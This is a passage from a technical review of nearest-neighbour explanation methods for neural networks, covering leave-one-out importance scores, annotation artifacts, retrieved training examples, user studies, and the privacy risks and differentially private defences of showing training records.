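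They also tested whether the methods account for context. In positive reviews containing "great", they replaced it with "awesome", "wonderful" or "impressive" and put "terribly" in front. This gave 66 reviews with phrases such as "terribly impressive", in which "terribly" strengthens the praise. They ranked the words of each review from most negative to most positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.1 with the gradient, 1.68 with softmax confidence and 7.9 with conformity.

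Conformity therefore did not rank "terribly" as the most negative word. But if these reviews were of average length, the middle rank would be about 10.5, so the results don't show that conformity captured how the word strengthens the praise. A word whose deletion changes no votes would also rank somewhere in the middle.

### Words that give away the label

Each SNLI pair consists of a sentence called the premise and a second sentence, the hypothesis, that may or may not follow from it. The people who wrote the hypotheses left accidental clues, called annotation artifacts. For example, they often wrote a contradiction by saying that someone was sleeping. A network can use such words to guess the label without comparing the two sentences.

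Wallace and colleagues computed the average importance rank of five known artifact words for each label, where 1 is the most important word in the input. The table shows three words for each label.

| Label | Word | Rank by conformity | Rank by softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | outdoors | 2.93 | 3.26 |
| Follows | outside | 4.08 | 4.80 |
| Follows | animal | 2.00 | 4.73 |
| Neither | tall | 1.09 | 2.61 |
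| Neither | competition | 2.33 | 5.56 |
| Neither | favorite | 1.69 | 3.89 |
| Contradicts | nobody | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Contradicts | sleeping | 1.64 | 2.34 |
| Contradicts | no | 2.53 | 5.74 |

Conformity ranked 14 of the 15 words as more important than softmax confidence did, and the two tied on "nobody". In one error, the network predicted that "a man is wearing a black shirt" followed from a premise about a man in a blue shirt. Conformity gave high importance to "wearing" instead of the color.

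These ranks suggest that conformity is useful for finding artifacts, but they don't show how much the network's output depends on those artifacts. The SNLI network's votes came from only two layers, 150 in all. A word could change many of these votes while barely changing the softmax probability. A direct test would be to replace "sleeping" with a word that isn't an artifact but leaves the correct label unchanged, then check whether the network's prediction changes.

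### Plausible words and faithful scores

Most of this evidence is about whether the highlighted words look sensible to people. Wallace and colleagues compared the heat maps with human judgment mainly by looking at examples, and they note that there was no standard way to evaluate heat maps. A method could highlight fewer words because it misses some that matter, as in the review with three adjectives.

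The "terribly" test has a similar limitation. If the network's output layer treats "terribly" as evidence against "positive", the low rank from softmax confidence correctly reflects a flaw in the network. Conformity leave-one-out describes the neighbor vote, so someone who uses the softmax prediction could miss that flaw because the conformity answer looks more sensible.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines importance scores as faithful if they predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the input or the model in ways that its training covered. This definition doesn't depend on human judgment. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared importance scores for internal features of GPT-2 with the effects of removing or strengthening those features. They concluded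 that predicting the size of an effect and predicting its direction need separate tests. The "terribly" test mainly concerns direction, and the number of highlighted words measures neither size nor direction.

### Unusual inputs

Deleting a word can also produce a text unlike anything in the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that this distorts importance scores. People expect the scores to reflect what a network learned from its data, but its response to unfamiliar text also depends on its random starting weights. Neighbor votes have the same problem because the same network computes the representations. A shortened review may lose votes because it is ungrammatical, even if the deleted word didn't describe the film.

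Hase and colleagues' remedy is to add a copy of each training text with most of its words removed. Across six datasets, this lowered BERT's accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points and raised its accuracy on texts with words removed by up to 22.9 points. Comprehensiveness, a standard measure of explanation quality, is how far the model's confidence falls when the words marked as important are removed. For explanations found by random search, the new training lowered comprehensiveness on every dataset, by up to 24 points. Part of the original fall in confidence probably came from the shortened texts being unfamiliar to the model.

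The problem may be smaller when only one word is missing. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found in *Double Trouble* that deleting one token lowered BERT's accuracy by 3.5 points on movie reviews, 4.9 on SNLI pairs and 1.1 on longer reading-comprehension texts. Replacing the token with a plausible alternative produced scores that agreed less well with the words people had marked than deleting it did. But conformity may still be sensitive to small oddities in the text, because a single vote can change it, while accuracy changes only when the predicted class does.

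Pham and colleagues also deleted the 10% of tokens that softmax leave-one-out ranked highest in every training and test review, then retrained BERT, so shortened texts were not unusual to the model. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6%, but only to 89.2% when the deleted tokens were chosen at random. Ordinary leave-one-out therefore finds informative words, and the same test would be a good way to compare it with the conformity version. Deleting words without retraining would be a less fair comparison, because Pham and colleagues found that such tests favor scoring methods that also delete words.

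A word's importance score can also change sharply as other words are removed. Sun and colleagues reproduce an example in which a program repeatedly deleted the least important word from a question about a company that "won free advertisement". Softmax leave-one-out ranked "advertisement" as the most important word in the first two steps and the least important in the third. A word's score depends on which other words are present, whether it is based on confidence or votes.

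### Calibration as a control

If overconfidence caused the poor softmax explanations, calibration might fix them. Wallace and colleagues tried temperature scaling and found no improvement. With two classes, as in the movie reviews, it can't change the order of the words at all. Let $s_i$ be the score gap in favor of the predicted class after deleting word $i$, and $s$ the gap for the complete text. At temperature $T$, the importance of the word is

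$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s/T}}-\frac{1}{1+e^{-s_i/T}}.$$

The first term is the same for every word, and the second increases with $s_i$ at any temperature, so the average rank of "terribly" would still be 1.68.

However, temperature scaling can change the words' relative importance. Suppose the gap is 6 for the complete text, 4 without one word and 1 without another. At $T=1$, the first word has 5.5% of the two words' combined importance. At $T=2$ it has 17.9%, so reducing overconfidence can spread the highlights over more words.

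Wallace and colleagues also replaced raw conformity with DkNN's calibrated score, which did no better. This is unsurprising, because calibration can create ties between words but can't reverse their ranking.

### Measuring more than lost votes

*Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) confirms that deleting one feature at a time is often uninformative for ordinary nearest-neighbor classifiers. The researchers removed features in order of their supposed importance and recorded how soon the predicted class changed. Their score runs from −1 to 1, and lower is better. On one set of medical images, single-feature deletion scored 0.880 for a nearest-neighbor classifier and 0.494 for a support vector machine, whose output varies continuously. Bley and colleagues suggest that removing one feature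 often can't change the outcome of a vote.

Their alternative compares distances. For a neighbor $u_i$ from the predicted class and a neighbor $u_j$ from the other class, they compute

$$z_{ij}=\lVert x-u_j\rVert^2-\lVert x-u_i\rVert^2.$$

This value changes smoothly even when the votes stay the same, and it can be divided among the features. The resulting method scored 0.189 on the same images and beat both deletion-based methods on 9 of 11 datasets. DkNN's 375 votes can show smaller changes than the single winning class used in this test, but a distance measure could detect that deleting "funny" had moved a review closer to the negative ones even if no vote changed.

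Another approach is to look for a sufficient set of features. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) defines a set as sufficient if its values determine the predicted class, whatever values the other features take. In a review that repeats its praise, "warm" and "funny" together might be sufficient even though neither word is necessary.

### Transformers and language models

No published work seems to test conformity leave-one-out on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Rajani and colleagues used a related method that combines neighbors and word importance differently, starting from errors that BERT, a transformer, made on SNLI pairs. For one pair that mentioned shirt colors, BERT wrongly predicted a contradiction. The nearest training examples also mentioned colors and were labeled "contradiction". The researchers used LIME, which estimates word importance by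 deleting random groups of words, to confirm that BERT was relying on the colors.

Adding edited sentence pairs to the training data corrected this error but created a new one. The model came to associate the word "not" with contradiction, and accuracy fell by 10% on pairs that contained a negation but whose hypothesis did follow from the premise. Again, the neighbors suggested the pattern and LIME confirmed it.

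In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) automated the search for such patterns. They used movie reviews that contained a numerical rating, such as "6/10". For each review, they ranked training examples by how close their BERT representations were to the review's, then trained a simple classifier to find words that distinguished the closest examples from the most distant. A rating was among the top five words for 99% of the test reviews, compared with 78% for the better of two gradient methods applied to the review alone. Every test review contained a rating, so the result doesn't show how often the method raises false alarms.

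They also checked that BERT used the ratings. Deleting the rating changed 9% of predictions, while replacing it with the most misleading rating, 1 for a positive review or 10 for a negative one, changed 38%. Deletion alone can therefore greatly understate how much a word can affect a prediction.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses neighbors to find which words in a supplied document support a word in a language model's answer. For each word in the document, the method stores the word and a vector for the text before it. It then looks for stored vectors close to the vector for the text before the answer word, and uses Shapley values to measure how much each stored word helps the neighbors predict the answer word. With Llama-3, the method found the right source passage for 92.5% of marked words in one dataset, while a simpler method that compares hidden representations found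 it for 83.9%.

Xiao and colleagues ran a deletion test on 1,000 news articles. They removed the sentences that each method ranked highest and measured how much the log probability of the model's original summary fell. For Llama-3, it fell by 1.01 with TokenShapley and by 0.72 with the simpler comparison. It fell by 1.38 with ContextCite, which learns from the effects of removing random groups of sentences and used 64 such groups here. ContextCite has an advantage because it directly optimizes the quantity the test measures.

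TokenShapley also measures something narrower than leave-one-out does, because a stored word can get a positive score only if it is identical to the answer word. The method can show where the model may have found a name or a date, but it can't give a positive score to a "not" elsewhere in the document that determined which name was correct.

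## What the retrieved examples explain and what they leave out

Retrieved training examples can also suggest why a network made a prediction. The most detailed case from Papernot and McDaniel is a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football in a stadium. A ResNet trained on ImageNet labeled it "basketball".

### The basketball case

The photograph came from *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017), an earlier study of racial bias. About 53% of ImageNet's basketball training images include a Black person and 55% include a white person. Stock and Cisse selected the basketball images that a network still classified correctly after ten steps of an alteration meant to fool it. Of these, 78% included a Black person and 44% included a white person. They also collected pairs of similar photographs that differed mainly in skin color. The network labeled every photograph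 of a Black person "basketball" and gave the matching photographs other labels.

Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten basketball images closest to the Obama photograph in the last hidden layer. The images showed seven Black players and three white players. The basketballs were similar in color to the football and were also in the air, and many players had white clothing and arm positions like those in the photograph. When they cropped out the football, the label changed to "racket". The ten closest racket images all showed white tennis players, many of them dressed in white with one hand in the air, against a green background like the one in the photograph.

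The neighbors show that the photograph shares several features with basketball images, but not which of those features affected the decision. The seven Black players are weak evidence that skin color mattered. If 53% of basketball images show a Black person, ten images chosen at random would include at least seven such images about 23% of the time. The white tennis players are also hard to interpret without knowing how many images in the racket class show Black players.

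The crop is better evidence because it changes the input. Obama is in both versions, so his skin color was not enough to produce "basketball" without the ball. It may still have been necessary, which could be tested by changing the skin color and keeping the ball. Cropping also removes some background and changes the framing, so the experiment needs a control that crops out a similar area but keeps the ball.

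Papernot and McDaniel concluded that both the ball and skin color contributed to the label. Their own experiment supports only the claim about the ball. The evidence about skin color comes from Stock and Cisse's image pairs, which may have differed in other ways too.

### Images and texts

Similar texts are harder to recognize than similar photographs, which people can compare at a glance. For movie reviews and SNLI sentence pairs, Wallace and colleagues found no retrieved examples that people could interpret. One likely reason is that a network trained to separate positive from negative reviews can place two reviews close together even if they share no subject or wording.

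Card and colleagues had more success with DWAC on question titles from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, but mainly when the titles were easy to classify. For a title about a menu item in Drupal, a website-building system, the closest training examples were other titles containing the word "Drupal". These examples had high weights and made a convincing explanation, although the title already contained the answer.

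A harder title was "save data from editable division", which belongs to the class Ajax, a web-programming technique. Its neighbors included a Matlab question about passing data to a function and another about uploading data from Excel. These share the word "data" with the title but have little to do with Ajax. The low weights are more useful here than the examples, because the user can see from them that the prediction has little support.

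### Which features made two examples close

A distance combines all the coordinates of a representation into one number. A squared distance of 4 can come from one coordinate that differs by 2 or from 100 coordinates that differ by 0.2 each. Individual coordinates also usually have no obvious meaning, so a user has to guess what the network treated as similar.

In *Improving Trust in Deep Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors*, Lee, Clarke and colleagues studied a network that classifies whether a drone is facing left of a forest trail, along it or to the right. They replaced the network's output layer with a vote among the three nearest training images. In some cases, the neighbors of an image of a path were images of rock walls with a similar color and texture. In another case, the shadow of a tree on the ground matched the silhouette of a tree against the sky. These similarities plausibly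 explain the matches, but the researchers identified them by looking at the images and did not test the explanations by altering the color or the shadow.

Word-importance scores can help with texts. Table columns have names, so one can account directly for the differences between a retrieved example and the input. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method from real-estate valuation. Suppose a similar house sold for $500,000, and the house being valued is 500 square feet larger and 3 miles farther from the center. If the model adds $100 per square foot and subtracts $5,000 per mile, the adjusted price is $500,000 + $50,000 − $15,000 = $535,000.

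Fixed rates like these can be wrong when the two houses are very different. Zhang and colleagues therefore change the attributes in small steps and follow the model's predictions along the way. In their user study, people estimated values more accurately with these adjusted examples than with unadjusted ones. The method would be harder to apply to photographs, which have no list of named attributes to change.

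Weighted averaging does not solve this problem. DWAC gives the exact weight of each example, but that weight still depends on a single distance.

### Whether the neighbors produced the prediction

Like any softmax network, the ResNet predicted "basketball" without looking up any of the ten images. But its output layer uses the same representation as the neighbor search, so two photographs with nearly identical last-layer representations must get nearly identical class scores. If the neighbors are close enough, they therefore show which training images the network treats alike at that layer.

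*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* includes a minimal test of whether retrieved examples depend on the network. Hanawa and colleagues ranked the training examples by similarity to an input, using a trained network and then one with random weights. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the examples are little evidence of what the network has learned. Distances in the last hidden layer passed on all six datasets. Distances computed over all the hidden layers together failed because the two rankings had a correlation above 0.7 on MNIST and on a vehicle dataset.

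This failure suggests that DkNN could fail too, but the two methods combine layers differently. Hanawa and colleagues joined all the layers into one vector, in which a large early layer can dominate the distance, whereas DkNN gives each layer the same number of votes. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, since neighbors can depend on the trained network without explaining a particular prediction.

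Neighbors do produce DWAC's predictions and DkNN's own labels, but not a softmax prediction displayed beside them.

### Closeness and influence on training

A training example can be close to an input without having had much effect on the network's weights, although Wallace and colleagues describe the closest examples as influential. In a single training step, an example changes the weights of a softmax output layer in proportion to its residual, which is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the labeled class's entry. Near the end of training, a clear photograph of a cat might get a probability of 0.999 for "cat", and an unclear one 0.6. Their residuals for "cat" are about 0.001 and 0.4 in size, so the unclear photograph changes the output weights about 400 times as much if the two representations are equally long. The clear photograph may still be the nearest neighbor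 of a new photograph of a cat.

Hanawa and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the most relevant training example. The table shows how often that example belonged to the class predicted for the input. The last column gives the results of their test for narrower classes, for which they randomly grouped the original classes into two broad ones. The figures are averages over their experiments.

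| How the example was chosen | Same class | Same original class within a broad class |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of raw inputs | 66.9% | 62.1% |
| Cosine similarity in the last hidden layer | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine similarity over all hidden layers | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Influence functions | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 99.6% | 75.3% |

In the second test, the last hidden layer was barely better than the raw inputs. The neighbors it gave usually had the right broad label but often showed the wrong kind of animal or object, which fits the evidence that training can erase differences within a class.

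Influence functions did badly on these two tests because they kept selecting the same few examples with unusually large gradients, whatever the input. Their estimates could still be correct, because the tests measure whether an example seems plausible as an explanation, not whether it influenced training. A photograph of a dog can affect how a network classifies cats, even though it looks like a strange explanation for the label "cat".

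Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine similarity of gradients, which scored highest in both tests. An example's gradient describes how its loss changes with each of the network's weights. For a linear classifier with a softmax, the similarity splits into two factors:

$$\cos(g,g')=\cos(r,r')\,\cos(x,x').$$

Here $g$ and $g'$ are the gradients of the two examples, and $x$ and $x'$ are their inputs. With two classes, $\cos(r,r')$ is 1 when the labels match and −1 when they differ. Among examples with a positive $\cos(x,x')$, those with the same label therefore always rank above those with a different label. Much of the near-perfect score for choosing the same class comes from the measure's use of the labels. The second test is more informative, because the broad-class labels don't reveal the original labels.

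The best evidence that neighbors are influential comes from the experiment that removed frequently retrieved examples from BERT's training data, but it did not test the neighbors of any one input. Weighted averaging does not provide that missing evidence, because support influence does not measure an example's effect on training.

### Neighbors from only one class

Papernot and McDaniel retrieved neighbors of the Obama photograph only from the basketball class, so all ten had to be basketball images. Restricting the search this way can make a wrong prediction look well supported, because a large class often contains a few unusual images that resemble a misclassified input, and the search will find them.

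Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, asked 60 people to judge whether a network had identified a bird correctly. One group saw five similar images from the predicted species, while the other saw one image from each of the network's five most probable species.

| Images shown | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted species | 91.0% | 22.3% |
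| One from each of five species | 79.8% | 49.3% |

People who saw several species caught more than twice as many errors but also rejected more correct predictions. The network had misclassified half of the images in the pool, but it was wrong on only 11.4% of the full test set. If people accepted and rejected predictions at the same rates on the full test set, they would judge 83.2% of predictions correctly with one species and 76.3% with five. Someone who accepted every prediction would be right 88.6% of the time. At these rates, showing several species improves overall accuracy only if the network is wrong on more than about 29% of inputs. It could still be worthwhile when missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a correct prediction.

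Showing the nearest examples regardless of class would also avoid the problem, and ordinary DkNN searches already do this. DWAC's full average includes every class too, although a short list of its closest examples may leave some out.

### Vote counts without distances

Three neighbors' votes for "left" count the same whether the neighbors are almost identical to the input or far from it. Checking whether the neighbors disagree also misses many errors. In the forest-trail experiment, the three neighbors were unanimous for 261 of the classifier's 531 errors.

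In the counts reported by Lee, Clarke and colleagues, only 5.7% of the predictions with a unanimous vote were wrong, compared with 42% of the others. Disagreement in the vote was therefore a useful reason to check a prediction, although checking only those cases would have found only about half of the errors. These results are more encouraging than their conclusion that the vote was not a reliable sign of a correct prediction.

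Displaying the distances beside the retrieved images shows how close each example is to the input, but a distance of 0.2 means little on its own. DWAC's credibility score solves this problem. A display that shows only each example's share of the total weight still hides the distances.

### Whether examples help people judge a model

Retrieved examples can help developers find problems that are not apparent from accuracy alone. Lee, Clarke and colleagues first split their trail images at random into training and test sets, and accuracy was close to perfect. The neighbors showed that this was because almost every test image had a nearly identical training image, taken a fraction of a second earlier or later. After the researchers separated the two sets by at least 16 frames, the neighbor vote was 89.8% accurate and the original network 89.1%.

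Showing examples has had mixed results for people who have to decide whether to accept a prediction. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, reports that examples are persuasive and often lead people to rely more on predictions, even wrong ones.

The way the examples are chosen affects how people judge a network's errors. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) asked 98 people to judge a network's readings of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Each person saw three training images from the predicted class. One group saw ordinary nearest neighbors, and the other saw images chosen for features typical of the class. On a five-point scale of how correct the prediction seemed, wrong predictions averaged 2.83 with ordinary neighbors and 2.49 with typical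 images. Ratings of correct predictions were almost the same, at 4.35 and 4.33.

The typical images were less similar to the digit being classified than the ordinary neighbors were, which probably made errors easier to see. This made the typical images more useful for checking the prediction but worse at showing which training images the network represented most similarly. No group judged the digits without examples, so the study can't show whether ordinary neighbors were better than no examples.

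Showing how the model performed on the retrieved examples can also help. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that examples supported appropriate reliance better than feature-based explanations, partly because people took it as a strong warning when the model had misclassified both examples shown. This warning will rarely appear if the network classifies nearly all its training data correctly, so a system that relies on it should retrieve labeled examples kept out of training.

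The benefit also depends on how well people do without help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed a study in which people tried to detect deceptive texts. They were not very good at it unaided, and an ideal decision-maker could gain substantially from seeing two nearest neighbors, though real users may gain less.

Because user studies are expensive, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (*Beyond Proxy Metrics*, 2026) tested 14 language models that can also read images as substitutes for human participants. They adapted five earlier studies, including one that showed people two nearest neighbors, and checked whether the models' scores put the types of explanation in the same order as people's scores did. The scores themselves didn't need to match, so a model that scored five points higher than people with every type would still produce the same order.

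Language models are more likely to rank two groups in the wrong order when the difference between them is small. In one of the studies, people who learned from counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the outcome, were 63.6% accurate, compared with 61.4% for those who learned from causal explanations. A model that overestimated the causal group's accuracy by three points more than the counterfactual group's would reverse their order. The models' rankings tended to agree with people's, but in a study of improving a classifier, the agreement was clearly above zero for only five of the 14 models. Two ways of choosing neighbors may differ by just a few points, so comparing them will probably still require human participants.

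## Privacy when training examples are shown

Showing users similar training examples exposes people's records when the examples are patients or borrowers. One of DWAC's test datasets consists of loans from Lending Club, an online lender. If a bank used such a classifier and explained each decision with the three most similar past loans, an applicant would see three other people's incomes, jobs and debts, and whether they had repaid. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that explanations based on examples may reveal sensitive details about people in the training data.

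### Disclosure, membership and reconstruction

Showing a training example discloses its contents and confirms that the classifier was trained on it. If the example is a loan record, removing the borrower's name may not protect them. A viewer who knows the only dentist in a small town could recognize that dentist's record and learn that the loan went unpaid.

Membership inference means finding out whether a particular person's record was in the training set, sometimes without seeing the record. In *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, describes a model trained on hospital records to predict when patients will go home. Confirming that someone's record was in the training set reveals that this person visited one of those hospitals. The risk is small when the training data cover the general population,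 but serious when they cover only people with dementia or HIV.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that learning that someone's record is in a dataset often reveals little else about them. An attacker can infer a person's diagnosis with certainty only if every record that matches the person's known traits shows the same diagnosis. The dataset must also cover the whole population, because otherwise the matching record could belong to someone else. Similarly, if a displayed loan belongs to a dentist in a town with two dentists, a viewer can't be certain which one it belongs to. But the review accepts that membership in a medical dataset can itself reveal a diagnosis.

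In reconstruction, someone collects records from many explanations until they hold a large part of the dataset.

### How much example explanations revealed

In *Privacy Risks of Explaining Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) measured these leaks for explanations that show the most influential training records. They defined a record's influence as the change in the model's loss on the input when they retrained the model without that record. They trained logistic regressions on 2,000 records of diabetic hospital patients, 2,000 census records (the Adult Income data) or 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. They used a network trained on ImageNet to represent the photographs.

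Researchers requested an explanation for every training record and checked whether the record appeared in its own explanation. If it does, it was certainly in the training set.

| Training data | One record shown | Five shown | Ten shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Dogs and fish | 16% | 24% | 28% |
| Census records | 10% | 21% | 28% |

Nearest-neighbor explanations would reveal close to 100% of the records in all three datasets on this test, because a training record is almost always among its own nearest neighbors.

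Unusual records were often the most exposed. When explanations showed five records, they revealed 84% of the bird photographs, which made up 0.6% of the dog and fish data. They also revealed every hospital patient under ten years old, though each set of 2,000 had only about four. In the census data, they revealed 40% of people of Asian or Pacific Islander origin, but 16% of Black people and only 1% of people under 20. Shokri and colleagues point out that almost nobody under 20 had a high income, so the model could predict this group's label without relying on any particular record. Exposure therefore seems to depend more on how hard a record's label is to predict than on how small its group is.

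In the reconstruction test, the method recovered 99.4% of the dog and fish photographs, 4.6% of the census records and 4.0% of the hospital records. It can recover at most about as many records as the data have features. Each photograph had 2,048 features, more than the number of photographs, while each census record had 104 and each hospital record had 127.

Random inputs revealed far fewer records. After 1,000 of them, with ten records shown each time, less than 2% of the photographs had appeared, because the same few influential ones were shown repeatedly. Realistic inputs revealed many more than random ones did. Nearest neighbors usually vary more with the input than influential examples do, so ordinary use of a system that shows nearest neighbors would probably expose a larger share of the records.

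### Records inside the classifier

Unlike a softmax network, DkNN and DWAC need the stored representations and labels for every prediction, so their predictions depend on individual records even when the examples are hidden. If DWAC gives one past borrower nearly all the weight for an applicant, its prediction is in effect that borrower's label.

The ICO guidance names k-nearest-neighbor models because they contain some of their training data by design. Anyone who obtains such a model can get the data without attacking it, so an organization that shares the model must treat this as a transfer of personal data. The guidance refers to raw data, whereas DWAC can store just the representations, which are lists of numbers. But each list still belongs to one borrower and comes with a label for whether that person repaid, so it is hardly anonymous.

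The guidance also warns that explanations can make privacy attacks easier, but describes the likelihood and severity of this risk as unsettled. Organizations still have to explain their decisions. The main UK guidance on this, *Explaining decisions made with AI* by the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, has been under review since a new data law came into force in June 2025.

*Exploring Privacy Preservation in Outsourced K-Nearest Neighbors with Multiple Data Owners* (2015) considers hospitals that pool patient records for a disease classifier run by a cloud company. Encryption can hide the records from the company, but the person who receives a prediction still learns whatever that prediction reveals.

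Storing records separately makes them easier to delete. *Private Prediction Strikes Back!* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives this as an advantage of neighbor classifiers when people use their legal right to have their data erased. Deleting a borrower from DWAC's stored examples immediately removes that borrower's weight in predictions. However, the record also helped train the network, and removing that effect would require retraining.

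### Showing only weights and labels

When the training data must stay private, Card and colleagues propose showing only the weights and labels of the closest training examples. A loan applicant might see that the three closest past loans had weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and were all repaid. This still shows how unusual the application is, as a credibility score would, but the applicant can't see how the loans are similar or whether the similarity is relevant. Card and colleagues consider DWAC best suited to fields where people can inspect the training data.

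Weights can also reveal whether a record was in the training set. DWAC's weight is $\exp(-d^2)$, so anyone who sees the exact weight can calculate the distance $d$, and a weight of 1 means a distance of zero. If someone enters a past borrower's details and the display shows a weight of 1 beside the label "defaulted", it has probably revealed that the borrower is in the training set and defaulted. Rounding the weights would make this less certain. Showing only credibility would hide the closest record's label but could still reveal that a record was in the training set, because a training record adds to its own class's total and so is likely to have unusually high credibility.

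Vote counts can also reveal whether a text was in the training set. In *Differentially Private Datastore Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Inference*, Abouelenein and Torki (2026) built a text classifier that hashes training examples into buckets and stores only the number of examples with each label in each bucket. The classifier never displays an example, but an attacker who already knew half of the 8,000 training examples guessed membership correctly 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Empty buckets may account for part of this leak, since a text that falls into an empty bucket can't be in the training set.

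### Replacing the real records

Using cluster averages as the support set keeps individual records out of the final step. Wang and Sabuncu found little loss of accuracy with one average per class. However, calibration error rose from 3.3% to 6.1% on the bird photographs and from 9.2% to 12.1% on the aircraft, while falling slightly on the dogs.

Averaging does not guarantee privacy. With ten averages for each of iNaturalist's 10,000 species, its 500,000 training images give only five images per average. Some clusters may contain a single image, in which case the average is that image's exact representation. The closest-cluster set uses real images, so it gives them no protection.

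A bank could ask past borrowers for permission and show only the records of those who agree. If the classifier still averages over everyone, the records shown illustrate the prediction but don't fully account for it. If it averages only over those who agreed, the display accurately reflects how the prediction was made, but the classifier has fewer examples. People with unusual or embarrassing histories may be the least willing to agree, which would leave gaps where examples are already scarce.

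Artificial records avoid the need for permission, but a program that generates them can reproduce real ones. Koskela, Kulkarni and Zumot (2025), in *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search*, describe generators that limit this risk with differential privacy. Users can reuse the artificial examples without further loss of privacy. But the generators require heavy computation and a language model's token scores, which many services do not provide.

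### Limiting queries

The ICO suggests monitoring queries for suspicious patterns and limiting how many each user can make. These measures slow reconstruction, but they also restrict legitimate users. They do little against membership inference, because a single query can confirm that a record is present, and they stop working once the provider hands over the whole model.

In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and found no defense that works in every case. Limits on an attacker's own queries don't help against attacks that use an explanation made for someone else and then shared, leaked or stolen. Turning off explanations may not help either, because an attacker can sometimes derive explanations from the predictions.

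Oksuz and colleagues recommend measuring how much an explanation leaks by comparing the same attacker's success with and without the explanation. For a neighbor classifier, this comparison would miss the information from stored records that the predictions already leak.

### Differentially private voting

A procedure $M$ is differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any set of outputs $S$ by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$:

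$$P(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S).$$

Here $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ by one record. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy. To make a neighbor vote private, one adds random noise to each class's count and outputs only the class with the highest noisy count.

Voting suits this approach because adding or removing one person changes at most one of an input's $k$ neighbors, as *Private kNN* (2020) points out. One class may gain a vote and another lose one, so the counts change by at most $\Delta=2$ in total. Laplace noise with scale $\Delta/\varepsilon$ is then enough. With $\varepsilon=1$, the noise on each count averages two votes in size, which matters little with 75 neighbors. In a four-layer DkNN, one record can change a neighbor in every layer, so the average noise would be eight votes out of 300.

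This is the privacy loss from a single prediction. Losses add up, so ten predictions with $\varepsilon=1$ have a combined $\varepsilon$ of up to 10. Answering many queries therefore requires much more noise. *Auditing Private Prediction* (2024) tested a private neighbor classifier on 1,000 queries, using 200 neighbors and, for images, noise with a standard deviation of 30 votes. That much noise would reverse a vote of 150 to 50 about 1% of the time and a vote of 110 to 90 about 32% of the time.

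Another approach gives each record its own privacy budget. A record uses up its budget only when it contributes to a prediction, and the system drops the record before it exceeds that budget. Koskela and colleagues used this method with a language model that answers each question ten times, each time using four retrieved examples, and counted each answer as a vote. In their text classification tests, each example could be used only once, so 200 questions, at 40 examples each, would use up 8,000 examples. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the noise had a scale of about ten votes, as large as the total number of votes on a question.

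Abouelenein and Torki add noise to the stored counts once, after which anyone can make unlimited queries without further privacy loss. The table shows the average loss of accuracy on seven text datasets and the attacker's success rate on one of them. The last column is $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$, the highest success rate the definition allows an attacker who starts with even odds.

| $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy lost (points) | Correct membership guesses, measured | Highest possible under the guarantee |
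|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 70.2% | 100% |
| 8 | 2.0 | 60.0% | 99.97% |
| 5 | 2.6 | 57.2% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 53.6% | 95.3% |
| 1 | 5.0 | not reported | 73.1% |
| 0.1 | 14.1 | not reported | 52.5% |

The noise worked well against this attacker, but at $\varepsilon=3$ or more the guarantee is weak, and a better attack might succeed more often. Strong guarantees greatly reduced accuracy on some tasks. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 53.2% on question topics, but only from 89.7% to 88.4% on movie reviews.

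Private voting would protect training examples less completely in DkNN and DWAC than in Abouelenein and Torki's method. Abouelenein and Torki took their representations from an existing language model, so the training examples affected predictions only through the noisy vote counts. DkNN and DWAC also use the examples to train the network, and adding noise to the votes doesn't hide the examples' effect on the network. They would also need private training or a network trained on other data.

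Adding noise for privacy can also make DWAC unreliable on unusual inputs. Each record adds at most 1 to its class's total weight, so adding Laplace noise with a scale of $1/\varepsilon$ to the totals would make one prediction private. With $\varepsilon=1$, the noise would typically be as large as the weight of one perfect match. For an applicant with few similar past borrowers, the noise could easily exceed the total weight from real records.
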